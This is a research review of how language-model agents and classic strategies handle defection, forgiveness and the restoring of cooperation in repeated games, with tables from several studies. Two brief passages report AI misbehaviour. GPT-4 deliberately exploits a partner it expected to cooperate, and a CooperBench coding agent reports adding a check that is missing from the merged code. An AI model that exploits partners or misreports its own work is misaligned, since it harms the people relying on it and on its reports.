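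The researchers concluded that reasoning models cooperate less than older kinds of models. The models they tested date from early 2025 or before, and the difference has since become less clear. In *CoopEval*'s single-round games (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), newer models defected almost all the time, whether or not they used reasoning. Only the older GPT-4o often cooperated.

### Mediators and contracts

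*CoopEval* compared four kinds of rules that can make cooperation worthwhile even for agents that care only about their own points. Six models played the same four games as in *The Memory Curse*: Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B and two versions of Gemini 3 Flash, one with reasoning and one without. The researchers tried every combination of models three times.

Two of the rules, repetition and reputation, rely on the players' past behaviour. Under repetition, partners meet again with a probability of 0.8 and see their last three rounds. Under reputation, players change partners every round but can see each new partner's record. In one version, they also see the records of that partner's earlier partners.

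The other two change the game. A mediator is a published plan that chooses moves for every agent that delegates its decision. In *CoopEval*'s prisoner's dilemma, each player gets 2 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets 0. Suppose a mediator cooperates for both players if both delegate, and defects for a player that delegates alone. An agent that delegates then gets 2 if its partner also delegates, and otherwise gets what it would have gotten by defecting. It never does worse by delegating, so it can delegate without trusting its partner.

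A contract attaches payments to actions. If a defector has to pay its partner 2 points, defecting on a cooperator earns only 1 point, while cooperating with a defector earns 2. Cooperating is then the better choice whatever the partner does. In *CoopEval*, each agent proposed a mediator or a contract, the agents voted on the proposals, and each then decided whether to use the winning one.

The table shows average payoffs on a scale from 0 (everyone defects) to 1 (everyone cooperates). The last column shows the result after simulated competition, in which models that earned more gradually replaced those that earned less.

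| Rule | All models equally common | After competition |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Reputation, with partners' partners | 0.23 | not measured |
| Reputation, simple records | 0.32 | not measured |
| Repetition | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Mediator | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contract | 0.80 | 1.00 |

Contracts did best on average. The results varied too much between games to be sure that mediators beat repetition. With contracts, Gemini without reasoning earned 1.14 on average, more than it would have if everyone had cooperated, while Claude earned 0.56. GPT-4o did poorly with mediators, partly because it often failed to delegate.

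Competition drove out the more cooperative models when none of these rules applied, but with repetition, mediators or contracts it favoured agents that made good use of cooperation. An operator that keeps replacing its lowest-earning agents could therefore help or prevent a recovery, depending on the rules.

The agents had the rules from the start, so the experiment shows how well the rules establish cooperation, not how well they restore it. All the rules also still allow an outcome in which everyone defects and ignores the mediator or rejects the contract. After a collapse, agents might reject even a good proposal. Some results are encouraging, since most contracts that won the vote were accepted by every player and one well-designed proposal was often enough, but those agents had no history of betrayal.

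### Why reputation may not help a defector return

Records of past behaviour did little to encourage cooperation in *CoopEval*. Models defected 80 to 100 per cent of the time against a partner that had defected in the previous round, but they also cooperated less with a partner that had just cooperated than with one that had no record. If other agents respond this way, a reputation system gives a defector little incentive to start cooperating again.

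Ren, Fu and colleagues (2025) had much better results with a different kind of reputation in *Reputation as a Solution to Cooperation Collapse in LLM-based MASs*. Their 20 agents ran on GPT-4o mini, with prompts that made some favour the group and others themselves. After each meeting, agents wrote an assessment of their partner with a score from −1 to 1, passed on gossip if they wished, and decided whether to keep the partner for future games. The table shows how often agents cooperated near the end of a prisoner's dilemma, a voluntary energy-saving programme and an investment game.

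| | Prisoner's dilemma | Energy saving | Investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 93% | 85% | 98% |
| Without gossip | 90% | 81% | 96% |
| Gossip but no reputations | 46% | 29% | 26% |
| Neither | 9% | 19% | 17% |

Partner choice probably explains much of the difference from *CoopEval*, where partners changed at random. The cooperative agents in Ren and colleagues' experiment formed dense clusters and cut their links with defectors. Such clustering allows cooperation to survive even when cooperators are a minority, as in the model described earlier. But the two experiments also used different models and prompts, so comparing them cannot show how much partner choice contributed.

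The same exclusion could make recovery harder for the agents outside the cluster. An isolated agent has few chances to show that it has changed. Gossip cannot fully solve this, because in this system it can lead an agent to drop a partner but not to link to an agent it has never met. About 90 per cent of the gossip was positive, which could help a reformed defector if other agents noticed the reform. But reputations were active from the first round, so the experiment shows how to prevent a collapse rather than how to recover from one. Turning the system on after cooperation had fallen to 9 per cent would test recovery, and agents would then start with mostly bad reputations.

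### Agents that rewrite their own rules

Agents may also have to agree on new rules during a collapse. In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (Rehm, 2026), five agents shared a simulated lake for up to 12 rounds. The fish left after each harvest doubled in number, up to the lake's capacity, and each agent needed seven fish a round. An agent that fell short and had no savings was out of the game for good. In some runs, agents could propose laws as short computer programs, preview their effects and vote on them. Laws that passed took effect automatically in every later round.

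Rehm ran eight models five times each in three versions of the lake. The table shows how often the game lasted all 12 rounds without any agent starving. Agents that the others voted out do not count as having starved.

| Lake | Fish available per round, once capacity settles | Fish needed | Without laws | With laws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plentiful | 50 | 35 | 52.5% | 75% |
| Declining | 32.5 | 35 | 5% | 5% |
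| Too small | 28 | 35 | 0% | 2.5% |

Laws appeared to help when there was enough fish for everyone and the only problem was overfishing, though the difference was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. In the declining lake, agents could have survived by saving fish early, but laws did not make them do so. In the smallest lake, restraint alone could not save everyone, so more trust would not have solved the problem.

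The agents could often think of a law that would help, but they would not pass it. Limits on catches passed 35 per cent of the time, while proposals that visibly removed a named agent passed only 1.6 per cent. In a separate test, Rehm put differently worded versions of the same removal law to agents. The law got 8 per cent of votes when the preview named the agent to be removed, and 55 per cent when the removal would happen only in a later crisis.

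A reserve was a less drastic solution. When the smallest lake came with 100 units in a common treasury, which agents could share out only by passing a law, the share of groups that survived without starvation rose from 2.5 to 27.5 per cent. Ten of the eleven successful groups kept all five members. Letting the models reason at greater length also produced eleven successes, but all of those groups removed at least one member.

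Acting early may also help. All seven groups that first removed a member in the opening three rounds avoided starvation, compared with one of the six that waited until at least halfway through. These numbers are small, and the groups that acted early may have been in better shape anyway. Still, a catch limit can only preserve the fish that remain, and a group that waits for a crisis may have none left.

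### Rules that rebuild trust and rules that replace it

Some rules give agents evidence about each other, while others let them cooperate without it. When agents interact repeatedly or have reputations, an agent can still earn more in the current round by defecting, so when it cooperates, its partner learns that it values future cooperation. A mediator or a binding contract removes the gain from defecting, so an agent's cooperation is little evidence of what it would do without the rule. Agents then have to trust whoever runs the mediator or enforces the payments, instead of each other.

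That makes contracts attractive straight after a collapse, when nobody expects cooperation, but it also suggests that cooperation would stop when the contract ended. Human experiments offer similar evidence. Contributions fell at once when Fehr and Gächter withdrew punishment, whereas in Bershadskyy's experiment they stayed fairly high for about seven rounds after groups could no longer talk. The games differed in other ways too, so the comparison is only suggestive. Galbiati and colleagues found that people learn less from cooperation under threat of a fine, which may help explain the difference.

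Cooperation rebuilt by new rules can also collapse when those rules end. If agents know that a repeated game is about to finish, they have little future benefit from cooperation left to protect. If a reputation system shuts down, partners who already know each other may continue to cooperate, but strangers have no record to judge each other by. None of these experiments with language models removed a rule after cooperation had formed, so it is unknown how long cooperation would last in either case.

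An operator could test this by phasing out a contract. In *CoopEval*'s prisoner's dilemma, a payment of 2 makes cooperation the better choice whatever the partner does. If the payment falls to 0.8, defecting earns 0.2 more than cooperating. An agent that still cooperates gives up that 0.2, so its partner can learn more from this choice than from cooperation under the full contract. The agent gives up no more than that even if the partner defects. The operator could keep lowering the payment while cooperation held and raise it if cooperation failed. The agents would also need to expect to meet again, because in a single round an agent that cares only about points would defect as soon as the payment fell below 1.

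## How forgiving should an agent be after a defection?

Without a contract or a mediator, an agent has to choose its own response when a partner defects. The partner can exploit an agent that never retaliates, but if the agent always retaliates, one accidental defection can start a feud, because the partner may retaliate in turn.

### How one mistake echoes

*Include noise*, from the documentation for Axelrod-Python's library of prisoner's dilemma strategies, shows such a feud between two tit-for-tat players. In the table, C means cooperate, D means defect, and an asterisk marks an accidental defection.

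| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Player A** | C | C | C | D* | C | D | C | D | D | D |
| **Player B** | C | C | C | C | D | C | D | D* | D | D |

A's mistake in round 4 makes B defect in round 5, which makes A defect in round 6. They keep taking turns defecting, so each averages 2.5 points a round instead of 3. In round 8, B is due to cooperate but defects by mistake. Both players have now defected in the same round, so both keep defecting for 1 point a round. Another mistake by one of them would only start them alternating again.

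Rarer errors delay this but don't prevent it. Molander (1985), in *The Optimal Level of Generosity in a Selfish, Uncertain Environment*, showed that tit for tat does drastically worse even at arbitrarily low error rates. What matters in a very long game is which kind of error is more common. If planned cooperation fails x times as often as planned defection, a formula from Núñez Rodríguez and Neves (2015), in *Evolution of cooperation in a particular case of the infinitely repeated Prisoner's*, gives two tit-for-tat players an average of

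(3 + 5x + x²)/(1 + x)²

points a round. That is 2.25 if both errors are equally common and 1.29 if x is 9. Among AI agents x may well be high, since a crash or an unreadable answer can turn cooperation into defection but rarely does the reverse. Short games suffer less. If each move goes wrong 1 per cent of the time, two agents have an 82 per cent chance of playing ten rounds without an error, but only a 13 per cent chance of playing 100.

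### How fast two agents recover, and at what price

The next table shows how many rounds two players with the same strategy need to return to mutual cooperation if they make no further mistakes. The last column gives each strategy's average long-run payoff per round against a partner that always defects, compared with 1 for a player that also always defects.

| Strategy | After one mistaken defection | After mutual defection | Points from a permanent defector |
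|---|---|---|---|
| Grim trigger | never | never | 1 |
| Tit for tat | never | never | 1 |
| Generous tit for tat, forgiving 1/3 of the time | 3 rounds on average | 4.2 rounds on average | 2/3 |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | 2 rounds | 1 round | 1/2 |

Win-stay, lose-shift leaves mutual defection at once because both players count 1 point as a loss and switch together. Generous players depend on chance. After mutual defection, each cooperates with probability 1/3, so both do with probability 1/9, exactly one does with probability 4/9, and neither does with probability 4/9. If exactly one cooperates, its partner will cooperate in the next round, and recovery then requires only that the player that has just met a defection forgives it. The chance of that is 1/3 in each round, so it takes three rounds on average. If E is the expected time from mutual defection, then

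E = 1 + (4/9 × 3) + (4/9 × E),

which gives E = 21/5, or 4.2 rounds.

Players who recover faster can still lose more points. After a mistaken defection, two win-stay, lose-shift players both defect for a round and lose 5 points between them compared with steady cooperation. Two generous players take longer on average but lose 3, because one of them cooperates in each round.

Operators often control only one of the two agents, so the partner's strategy also matters. A win-stay, lose-shift player in mutual defection with a tit-for-tat player never reaches mutual cooperation, because the two repeat a three-round cycle in which at least one of them defects in every round. A generous player in the same position reaches mutual cooperation after eight rounds on average.

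Against a permanent defector, a generous player gives up a point every third round. Win-stay, lose-shift gives one up every second round, because it earns 1 by defecting, switches to cooperation, earns 0 and switches back. The defector then averages 3 points a round, the same as it would get from mutual cooperation, so it has no reason to change. Against the generous player, it averages only 2⅓ points.

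### The greatest safe generosity

Molander also found that a player can add some generosity without inviting exploitation. Núñez Rodríguez and Neves credit Molander with a limit on the probability of forgiving a defection, which can be written as

min{1 − (T − R)/(R − S), (R − P)/(T − P)}.

With the usual payoffs this is min{1 − 2/3, 2/4}, or 1/3.

The first term covers a partner that defects once and then cooperates. The defection gains it T − R, or 2 points. If the generous player retaliates in the next round, the partner loses R − S, or 3 points. The partner therefore gains nothing overall by defecting as long as the generous player retaliates at least two thirds of the time. The second term covers a partner that always defects, which would do better than a cooperator only if the generous player forgave more than half of its defections.

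This limit applies when another round is always certain. If the next round happens only with probability w, the game may end before the agent can retaliate, and the first term becomes 1 − (T − R)/[w(R − S)]. An agent can therefore safely forgive less when it expects to part from its partner soon. The greatest safe generosity is about 0.26 at w = 0.9 and falls to zero at w = 2/3.

Forgiveness also works better when the partner can't predict which defections will go unpunished. Tit for two tats, which retaliates only after two defections in a row, never punishes a partner that defects every other round. That partner averages 4 points a round, while the tit-for-two-tats player averages 1.5. Against a generous player that forgives a third of defections at random, the same partner would average 3.

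Generosity makes it harder for cooperation to spread from a small minority. At w = 0.9, tit for tat earns 9 points against a permanent defector, who earns 14. A generous player earns only 6, and the defector earns 26. The share of the population that must be cooperating before cooperation can spread therefore rises from one seventeenth with tit for tat to one half with the generous strategy. Núñez Rodríguez and Neves describe an earlier simulation by Nowak and Sigmund that started with 100 strategies in equal numbers. Strategies close to always defecting spread first, then one close to tit for tat, and finally one that forgave about a third of defections. After a collapse, a population may therefore need strict reciprocators first and more generous ones once cooperation has spread.

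### Accepting punishment for one's own mistake

Generous players forgive at random because they can't tell whether a defection was deliberate, but the player that defected often can. Contrite tit for tat uses this knowledge, as Sigmund explains in *Direct Reciprocity*. Each player is in either good or bad standing, and both start in good standing. A player loses its good standing by defecting against a partner in good standing, and regains it by cooperating. A contrite player defects only when it is in good standing and its partner is not.

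Suppose A defects by mistake. B retaliates in the next round and keeps its good standing, because the retaliation is justified. A cooperates in that round, regains its standing, and doesn't retaliate afterwards. Both players earn 5 points over the two rounds, one less than they would have earned from steady cooperation. A permanent defector gains nothing from this rule after the first round, because it never regains its standing.

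Contrition fails when the players disagree about what happened. If each believes that it is in good standing and the other is not, both keep defecting and consider themselves justified. Win-stay, lose-shift would recover from the same misunderstanding. AI agents may be especially prone to such disagreements. For example, the coding agent in *CooperBench* that reported adding a check had no reason to doubt its good standing with its partner, even though the code was missing after the merge.

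A short history window causes a further problem, because a record of only mutual defections doesn't show who was at fault. An operator could have the game program track each agent's standing and report it to both agents. *Combination with anti-tit-for-tat remedies problems of tit-for-tat* (2016) presents a rule that corrects errors and prevents repeated exploitation without randomness, but it too assumes that players know exactly what they have earned.

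In *How to Cope with Noise in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Wu and Axelrod (1995) compared these approaches using tournaments, simulations and theory. Generous tit for tat was highly effective against players that had not adapted to errors. When the other players had adapted, contrite tit for tat did even better, restoring cooperation quickly without the risk of exploitation. Win-stay, lose-shift was not robust.

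The partner's strategy may matter this much because contrition repairs only a player's own mistakes. If a strict tit-for-tat partner defects by accident, a contrite player retaliates, the partner copies the defection, and the retaliation continues. A generous player can end this cycle whichever side made the mistake.

An agent can also forgive while checking what kind of partner it has. Otto Borufsen's program in Axelrod's second tournament did this. It mostly played like tit for tat, with extra rules for escaping alternating and mutual defection. Every 25 moves it checked how often its partner had cooperated, and switched to defecting if the partner seemed to be playing at random or defecting most of the time.

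In *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*, Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025) restored the code of the 63 entries and ran the tournament 25,000 times. Tit for tat won 63 per cent of the runs and Borufsen's program won 31 per cent. The researchers suggest that the escape rules helped little because the other entries were so cooperative. When they added errors and a wider range of opponents, several little-known entries did well, and they concluded that the original tournament had especially favoured tit for tat.

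### Leniency and forgiveness in people

In *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*, Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber (2012) studied how people respond when a defection may be a mistake. Their 384 participants played repeated prisoner's dilemmas with a 7/8 chance of continuing after each round. A player who cooperated gave up 2 points, and the partner gained 3, 4, 5 or 8, depending on the session. A computer reversed each move with a fixed probability, 1/8 in most sessions. Players learned when the computer had reversed their own move, but not when it had reversed their partner's.

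The researchers distinguish leniency, which means waiting before retaliating, from forgiveness, which means returning to cooperation after retaliating. They measured leniency by how often players kept cooperating right after their partner's first defection. To measure forgiveness, they looked at players who started by cooperating and then defected after their partner did, and counted how often those players cooperated in the next round. The table covers each participant's last four games.

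| Benefit to partner | Error rate | Cooperation | Leniency | Forgiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1/8 | 49% | 63% | 18% |
| 5 | 1/8 | 61% | 67% | 33% |
| 8 | 1/8 | 59% | 66% | 32% |
| 8 | 1/16 | 82% | 77% | 47% |
| 8 | none | 78% | 42% | 19% |

When the benefit was 8, players were more lenient and more forgiving if errors were possible. Many wrote afterwards that they had assumed a first defection was an error. Forgiveness was rarer than leniency in every condition, which suggests that people find it easier to hold off retaliating than to stop once they have started. Part of the gap may reflect differences between partners, because players are more likely to retaliate against someone who defects persistently.

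Fudenberg and colleagues then estimated which of 20 strategies best fitted the players' choices. With a benefit of 8 and an error rate of 1/8, tit for two tats accounted for 20 per cent of players, ordinary tit for tat for 7 per cent, and always defecting for 23 per cent. Another 11 per cent fitted a lenient form of grim trigger, which cooperates until there has been a defection in three rounds in a row and then never cooperates again. The researchers found no sign of win-stay, lose-shift at this error rate. The next table gives the average points per game that each strategy would have earned against the estimated mix of players, and shows that players did well to avoid win-stay, lose-shift.

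| Strategy | Benefit of 3 | Benefit of 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Always defect | 3.73 | 21.04 |
| Grim trigger | 3.02 | 23.99 |
| Tit for tat | 2.40 | 29.01 |
| Tit for two tats | 1.53 | 29.67 |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | 0.72 | 25.36 |

With a benefit of 3, players gained little from cooperating and 43 per cent of them used uncooperative strategies, so leniency and forgiveness lowered a player's earnings. With a benefit of 8, tit for two tats earned more than any other strategy that people used. A player who defected in the first round and then played tit for two tats would have earned slightly more, 29.73 points, but nobody seems to have done this.

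When the benefit of cooperation was 8, some 16 per cent of players defected in more than 85 per cent of their rounds and never found out that cooperating would have earned them more. How much money people gave away in a separate task did not predict how lenient they were, so lenient players were not simply kinder. FORRT's atlas of replications lists one attempt to repeat the study, *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*, and it succeeded.

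Leniency and forgiveness affect recovery differently. Two tit-for-two-tats players ignore a single mistake, but once both are defecting, neither will start cooperating again unprompted. They still return to cooperation more easily than two tit-for-tat players. If one of them cooperates even once, by accident or otherwise, its partner no longer sees two defections in a row and cooperates in the next round. Both cooperate in the round after that.

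### Mistake or policy?

Suppose a partner has just defected and ten rounds remain. If the partner is a tit-for-tat player that made a mistake, cooperating now restores cooperation and earns 30 points, while retaliating leads the two players to take turns defecting and earns 25. If the partner always defects, cooperating once loses one point. Forgiving once is therefore worthwhile if the chance that the defection was a mistake is above one in six. With 100 rounds left, a chance of 2 per cent is enough.

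That makes a strong case for forgiving a first defection, but the calculation leaves out a third kind of partner, the opportunist, which defects because it expects to be forgiven. A permanent defector makes only a small gain from one act of forgiveness, while an opportunist can exploit predictable forgiveness repeatedly. The limit on generosity is meant to deter opportunists, and it applies even when most defections are honest mistakes.

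A partner's earlier moves can help an agent judge whether a defection was a mistake or the partner's policy. Suppose that 77 per cent of partners always intend to cooperate, the rest always intend to defect, and one move in eight is the opposite of what the partner intended. Those shares are close to what Fudenberg and colleagues estimated with a benefit of 8, although real players also retaliate. The table shows the chance that a partner intends to cooperate, given its moves so far.

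| Partner's moves | Chance that it intends to cooperate |
|---|---|
| D | 32% |
| D, D | 6% |
| C, D | 77% |
| C, C, D | 96% |

A defection in the first round is probably deliberate, but one that follows two rounds of cooperation is almost certainly an accident. An agent whose record of earlier rounds has just been cleared would see only the defection, so it would have to treat both cases alike.

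After a collapse, even a complete record of past moves may not help an agent much in working out what kind of player it is facing. A tit-for-tat player caught in mutual defection makes the same moves as a permanent defector for as long as its partner keeps defecting. The two respond differently only when the partner cooperates, so an agent may have to cooperate and risk losing a point to find out which one it is facing.

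## How readily do AI agents trust a partner again?

After mutual defection, some language models immediately risk losing a point by cooperating again, while others never do. A single sentence in the prompt can change whether a model takes that risk. Programs that learn by trial and error find it harder to return to cooperation, because they learn from failed attempts to stop trying.

### GPT-4 after a single defection

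In *Playing repeated games with large language models*, Akata, Schulz and colleagues (2025) paired GPT-4 with a program that defected in the first of ten rounds and cooperated after that. GPT-4 cooperated in the first round and defected in the other nine. It did much the same when the researchers renamed or reordered the options, changed the cover story or lengthened the game. OpenAI's older text-davinci-003 was more forgiving, retaliating once against the same program and then cooperating to the end.

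GPT-4's apparent grudge also raised its score. In each round, a player earned 8 points for mutual cooperation, 5 for mutual defection, and 10 for defecting on a cooperator. GPT-4 earned 90 points by defecting on a partner that never retaliated, and would have earned 72 by forgiving it. When Akata and colleagues told GPT-4 beforehand that its partner would defect once and otherwise cooperate, it defected in all ten rounds. GPT-4 had good reason to expect cooperation in that case, so its defection was exploitation more than distrust.

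GPT-4 started cooperating again when it was told in the prompt that players sometimes make mistakes. The possibility of errors had a similar effect on the people in Fudenberg and colleagues' experiment.

### What newer models choose after each outcome

In *Strategies of cooperation and defection in five large language models*, Pal, Mallela and colleagues (2026) described the result of one round to a model and asked for its next move. They did this 50 times for each possible result, with the usual payoffs, neutral names for the two actions and no stated end to the game. All five models always cooperated after mutual cooperation. The table shows how often they cooperated after the other results.

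| Model | After being exploited | After exploiting the partner | After mutual defection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-5 | 0% | 54% | about 100% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 26% | 98% | 56% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0% | 2% | 42% |
| GPT-4o | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Four of the five models would therefore try to leave mutual defection, which a tit-for-tat player never does. Only Llama cooperated right after a partner exploited it.

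We can use these percentages to calculate how two copies of each model would recover if both always followed them and made no further mistakes. The last column gives each model's average payoff per round against a partner that always defects. A player that also always defects would get 1.

| Two copies of | Rounds to recover from one mistaken defection | Rounds to recover from mutual defection | Points from a permanent defector |
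|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | never | 1 | 0.50 |
| GPT-5 | 3.2 | 1 | 0.50 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 3.9 | 3.6 | 0.57 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 9.5 | 8.5 | 0.70 |
| GPT-4o | never | never | 1.00 |

Claude recovers immediately from mutual defection but not from a single accidental defection. It plays tit for tat, except that it cooperates after mutual defection. After an accidental defection, two copies therefore take turns defecting, as two tit-for-tat players do, but a second mistake by either copy would always end the cycle. Against a permanent defector, Claude's rule loses as much as win-stay, lose-shift and gives the defector just as little reason to change.

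Adding one sentence to the prompt could affect cooperation more than the choice of model. When Pal and colleagues added "Maximize your own number of points", Claude, Gemini and GPT-4o switched to defecting almost every time. When they added "Think about fair outcomes", all five models cooperated every time after mutual defection. Changing the length of the game had less consistent effects. GPT-5 cooperated less often after mutual defection as the chance of another round fell from 99 to 50 per cent, while Claude's answers stayed the same.

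The models answered questions about a described round and did not play through a breakdown. When Pal and colleagues had them play ten-round games against each other, cooperation never broke down, except that GPT-5 defected in the last round when it knew the game was ending. A recovery might also be less stable than the table suggests. When the description covered two rounds, Claude defected after a round of mutual cooperation if its partner had exploited it in the round before.

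### Recovery in games that models play out

In longer games, models have often been much slower to return to cooperation. In *Multi-Level Analysis of Communication in Multi-Agent LLM Games* (Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube, 2026), pairs of agents running on Google's Gemma 3 12B played 30 rounds, and a program reversed one move in ten at random. When the agents could not send messages, they chose to cooperate only 9 per cent of the time after mutual defection. If the two agents chose independently, both would choose to cooperate in fewer than one in a hundred of the rounds that followed mutual defection.

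In one of these games, an agent defected in round 6 to "probe the opponent's strategy". The two then retaliated out of step, each returning to cooperation just as the other defected. By round 20 each had concluded that the other was unlikely to cooperate again, and both defected until the end of the game.

In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, Affonso (2026) tested 25 models in a wide range of games, most of them ten rounds long. In the cooperation games, Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 93 per cent of the time after its partner had cooperated and 4.5 per cent after its partner had defected, while Gemini 3 Flash cooperated 84 and 0.3 per cent of the time. The rates after defection are low partly because some partners were programs that always defect, and a model does well to stop cooperating with those. The rates therefore do not show how a model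 would treat a partner that had changed. The models also saw the full history of each game, which can lower cooperation, and the most advanced models played only one game in each combination.

How readily Gemini 3.1 Pro cooperates after a defection depends heavily on the set-up. In Affonso's games, it cooperated after 0.4 per cent of its partners' defections. But in *From Apology to Action* (Ufeoshi, Di Stefano and colleagues, 2026), two copies of it cooperated in about 99 per cent of cases after being told that they had both just defected. Those copies had a chance to apologise first, and they knew about at most two past rounds. The experiments differ in too many ways to say which difference mattered.

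In *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games*, Yao, Chen and Zhang (2026) disrupted cooperation between two Gemini Pro agents. Each agent chose how much to produce, and higher total output lowered the price for both. They had settled on 3.75 units each when the researchers raised one agent's output to 5.625 in round 6. The other agent raised its own to 5. In round 7 the researchers cut the first agent's output to 2.5, and the other went back to 3.75.

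The agent that made the concession gave up about 6 of the 28 points it would have earned that round from ordinary cooperation. A smaller concession might also have worked, but Yao and colleagues report only this test. The forgiveness may not have been spontaneous. The sample prompt for their other game includes instructions to match a cooperative opponent and punish an exploitative one, and the agents in this game may have had similar instructions.

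### Strategies written in advance

A model can also write a complete strategy for a program to follow. *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems* (Zúñiga Bolívar, 2026) asked each of four models for 25 aggressive, 25 cooperative and 25 neutral strategies. Simulated populations of twelve agents then used the strategies in prisoner's dilemmas of 1,000 rounds. Types that earned more were more likely to produce copies, which replaced other agents until only one type remained.

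Some populations started with eight aggressive agents, two cooperative and two neutral, which resembles a population after trust has collapsed. If earnings made no difference, the aggressive type would take over in 67 per cent of runs. The table shows how often it took over with strategies from the simplest prompt. The last column covers runs in which a program reversed one move in ten.

| Model that wrote the strategies | Aggressive takeover, no errors | Aggressive takeover, with errors |
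|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 12% | 60% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 22% | 52% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 24% | 61% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36% | 63% |

When no moves went wrong, the cooperative and neutral minorities usually won. They earned nearly 3 points a round with each other, while many of the aggressive agents earned little among themselves. Errors removed most of that advantage. The results do not show how often a strategy forgave a single defection, but they suggest that strategies that can spread through a hostile population may fail to do so when moves sometimes go wrong.

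### Paying to check a teammate

A defection alone does not show whether an agent distrusts its partner or wants the extra points. Chen's escape game separates the two better because the agents have a common interest in getting out. Each starts with four coins and keeps whatever it has left if it survives and the team escapes. An agent can spend a coin to see a teammate's arithmetic puzzle and solve it for itself. If it doesn't, it sees only which agents have endorsed an answer, not the answer.

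Paying for a check can be a sign of distrust, but it may also reflect general caution. Chen measured that caution with the copies that kept no memory between games. The first three columns of figures show checks per game, and the last two show the share of checks aimed at the scripted teammate.

| Model | Checks, no memory | Checks, teammate always right | Checks after one failure in game 1 | Share on teammate, no memory | Share after the failure |
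|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 2.80 | 0.42 | 1.18 | 7% | 48% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.64 | 0.63 | 2.76 | 3% | 28% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.86 | 1.33 | 2.11 | 24% | 25% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5.30 | 2.20 | 2.19 | 24% | 25% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 1.94 | 1.15 | 2.32 | 14% | 20% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.16 | 5.69 | 5.17 | 26% | 22% |

The first four models cut their checks by roughly 60 to 85 per cent when the teammate was always right. GPT-5.4 mini cut them by about 40 per cent, and Gemini 2.5 Flash barely cut them. Trust formed more slowly if the teammate had failed at the start.

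The effect of that single failure varied widely between models. Over the ten reliable games that followed, Gemini 3.1 Pro made as many checks as it would have with no memory. GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.6 made fewer checks than they would have without memory, but more than with a teammate that had never failed. Claude Sonnet 4.6 made as few checks as it did with a teammate that had never failed, so by this measure the failure didn't reduce its trust.

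After a teammate failed, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro directed far more of their checks at it. The two Claude models did not single it out, and Opus checked the whole team more than it would have if nobody had failed. Checking everyone may be sensible if one wrong answer suggests a wider problem, but it also makes reliable teammates look suspect, and an operator cannot tell from these checks which teammate failed.

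### When two failures count for more than two

Chen also varied the timing of two failures. The table shows the two Claude models' results only for games in which the teammate was right.

| Games with a failure | Opus, checks per game | Opus, share on teammate | Sonnet, checks per game | Sonnet, share on teammate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 2.23 | 53% | 2.13 | 57% |
| 1 and 5 | 2.27 | 37% | 2.11 | 24% |
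| 4 and 5 | 2.51 | 27% | 2.87 | 39% |

The agents distrusted a teammate more after two failures in a row at the start than after two spread apart, even though the second of the spread failures was more recent. The total number of checks barely differed, so the timing changed whom the agents distrusted more than how cautious they were. Chen suggests that this happened because each agent carried a running summary from game to game, and two adjacent failures are easily summarised as "this teammate is unreliable". If so, the wording of that summary could affect recovery as much as the teammate's later behaviour.

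Opus, however, aimed a smaller share of its checks at a teammate that had failed in two consecutive games, 4 and 5, than at one whose two failures were spread out, possibly because three reliable games at the start had protected the teammate's reputation. Those early games had the opposite effect with GPT-5.1. In the last three games, it aimed 92 per cent of its checks at a teammate that had failed in games 4 and 5, compared with 82 per cent at one that had failed in games 1 and 2.

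These comparisons use only ten runs for each pattern of failures and five with a reliable teammate. The teammate's failures were wrong answers that gained it nothing. An agent that forgives such errors might not forgive a partner that defected for profit, which the escape game cannot test. The teammate was also scripted and could not react to being checked, whereas a real one might respond by withdrawing its own trust.

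An agent that refuses to trust again can do worse than one that is sometimes wrong, at least in a game where waiting is dangerous. Under every pattern of failures, Gemini 2.5 Flash checked the most and earned the least, while GPT-5.1 earned the most. Of Gemini's deaths, 99 per cent came from the random removals that happen when nobody submits a password.

### Why trial and error can keep learners defecting

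Reinforcement learners have to discover the benefits of cooperating through their own rewards. Suppose two of them are locked in defection and each tries cooperation at random in 5 per cent of rounds. On average, both cooperate in only one round in 400. For every round in which both cooperate, each learner cooperates alone in 19 others, earning 0 points instead of the 1 it would have earned by defecting.

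Q-learning, a common method, shows what this does to a learner. The program keeps an estimate of the long-run value of each action in each situation. After it acts, it updates the estimate for that action:

new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × (reward + δ × best estimate for the next round).

Here α sets how fast the program learns, and δ sets how much it values the future. With δ = 0.95, endless mutual defection is worth 1/(1 − 0.95), or 20 points. Cooperating alone and then going back to defection is worth 0 + 0.95 × 20, or 19. Cooperating together is worth 3 + 19, or 22, until the learner discovers that cooperation can continue.

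With 19 lone attempts for every joint one, the estimate for cooperating averages 19.15, below 20, so the learner keeps defecting. At α = 0.15, lifting the estimate from 19 to above 20 would take three joint attempts in a row. The chance that any given three attempts are all joint is 1 in 8,000. The true odds are slightly worse, because each learner also earns 5 points whenever its partner tries cooperation alone, which makes defecting look better.

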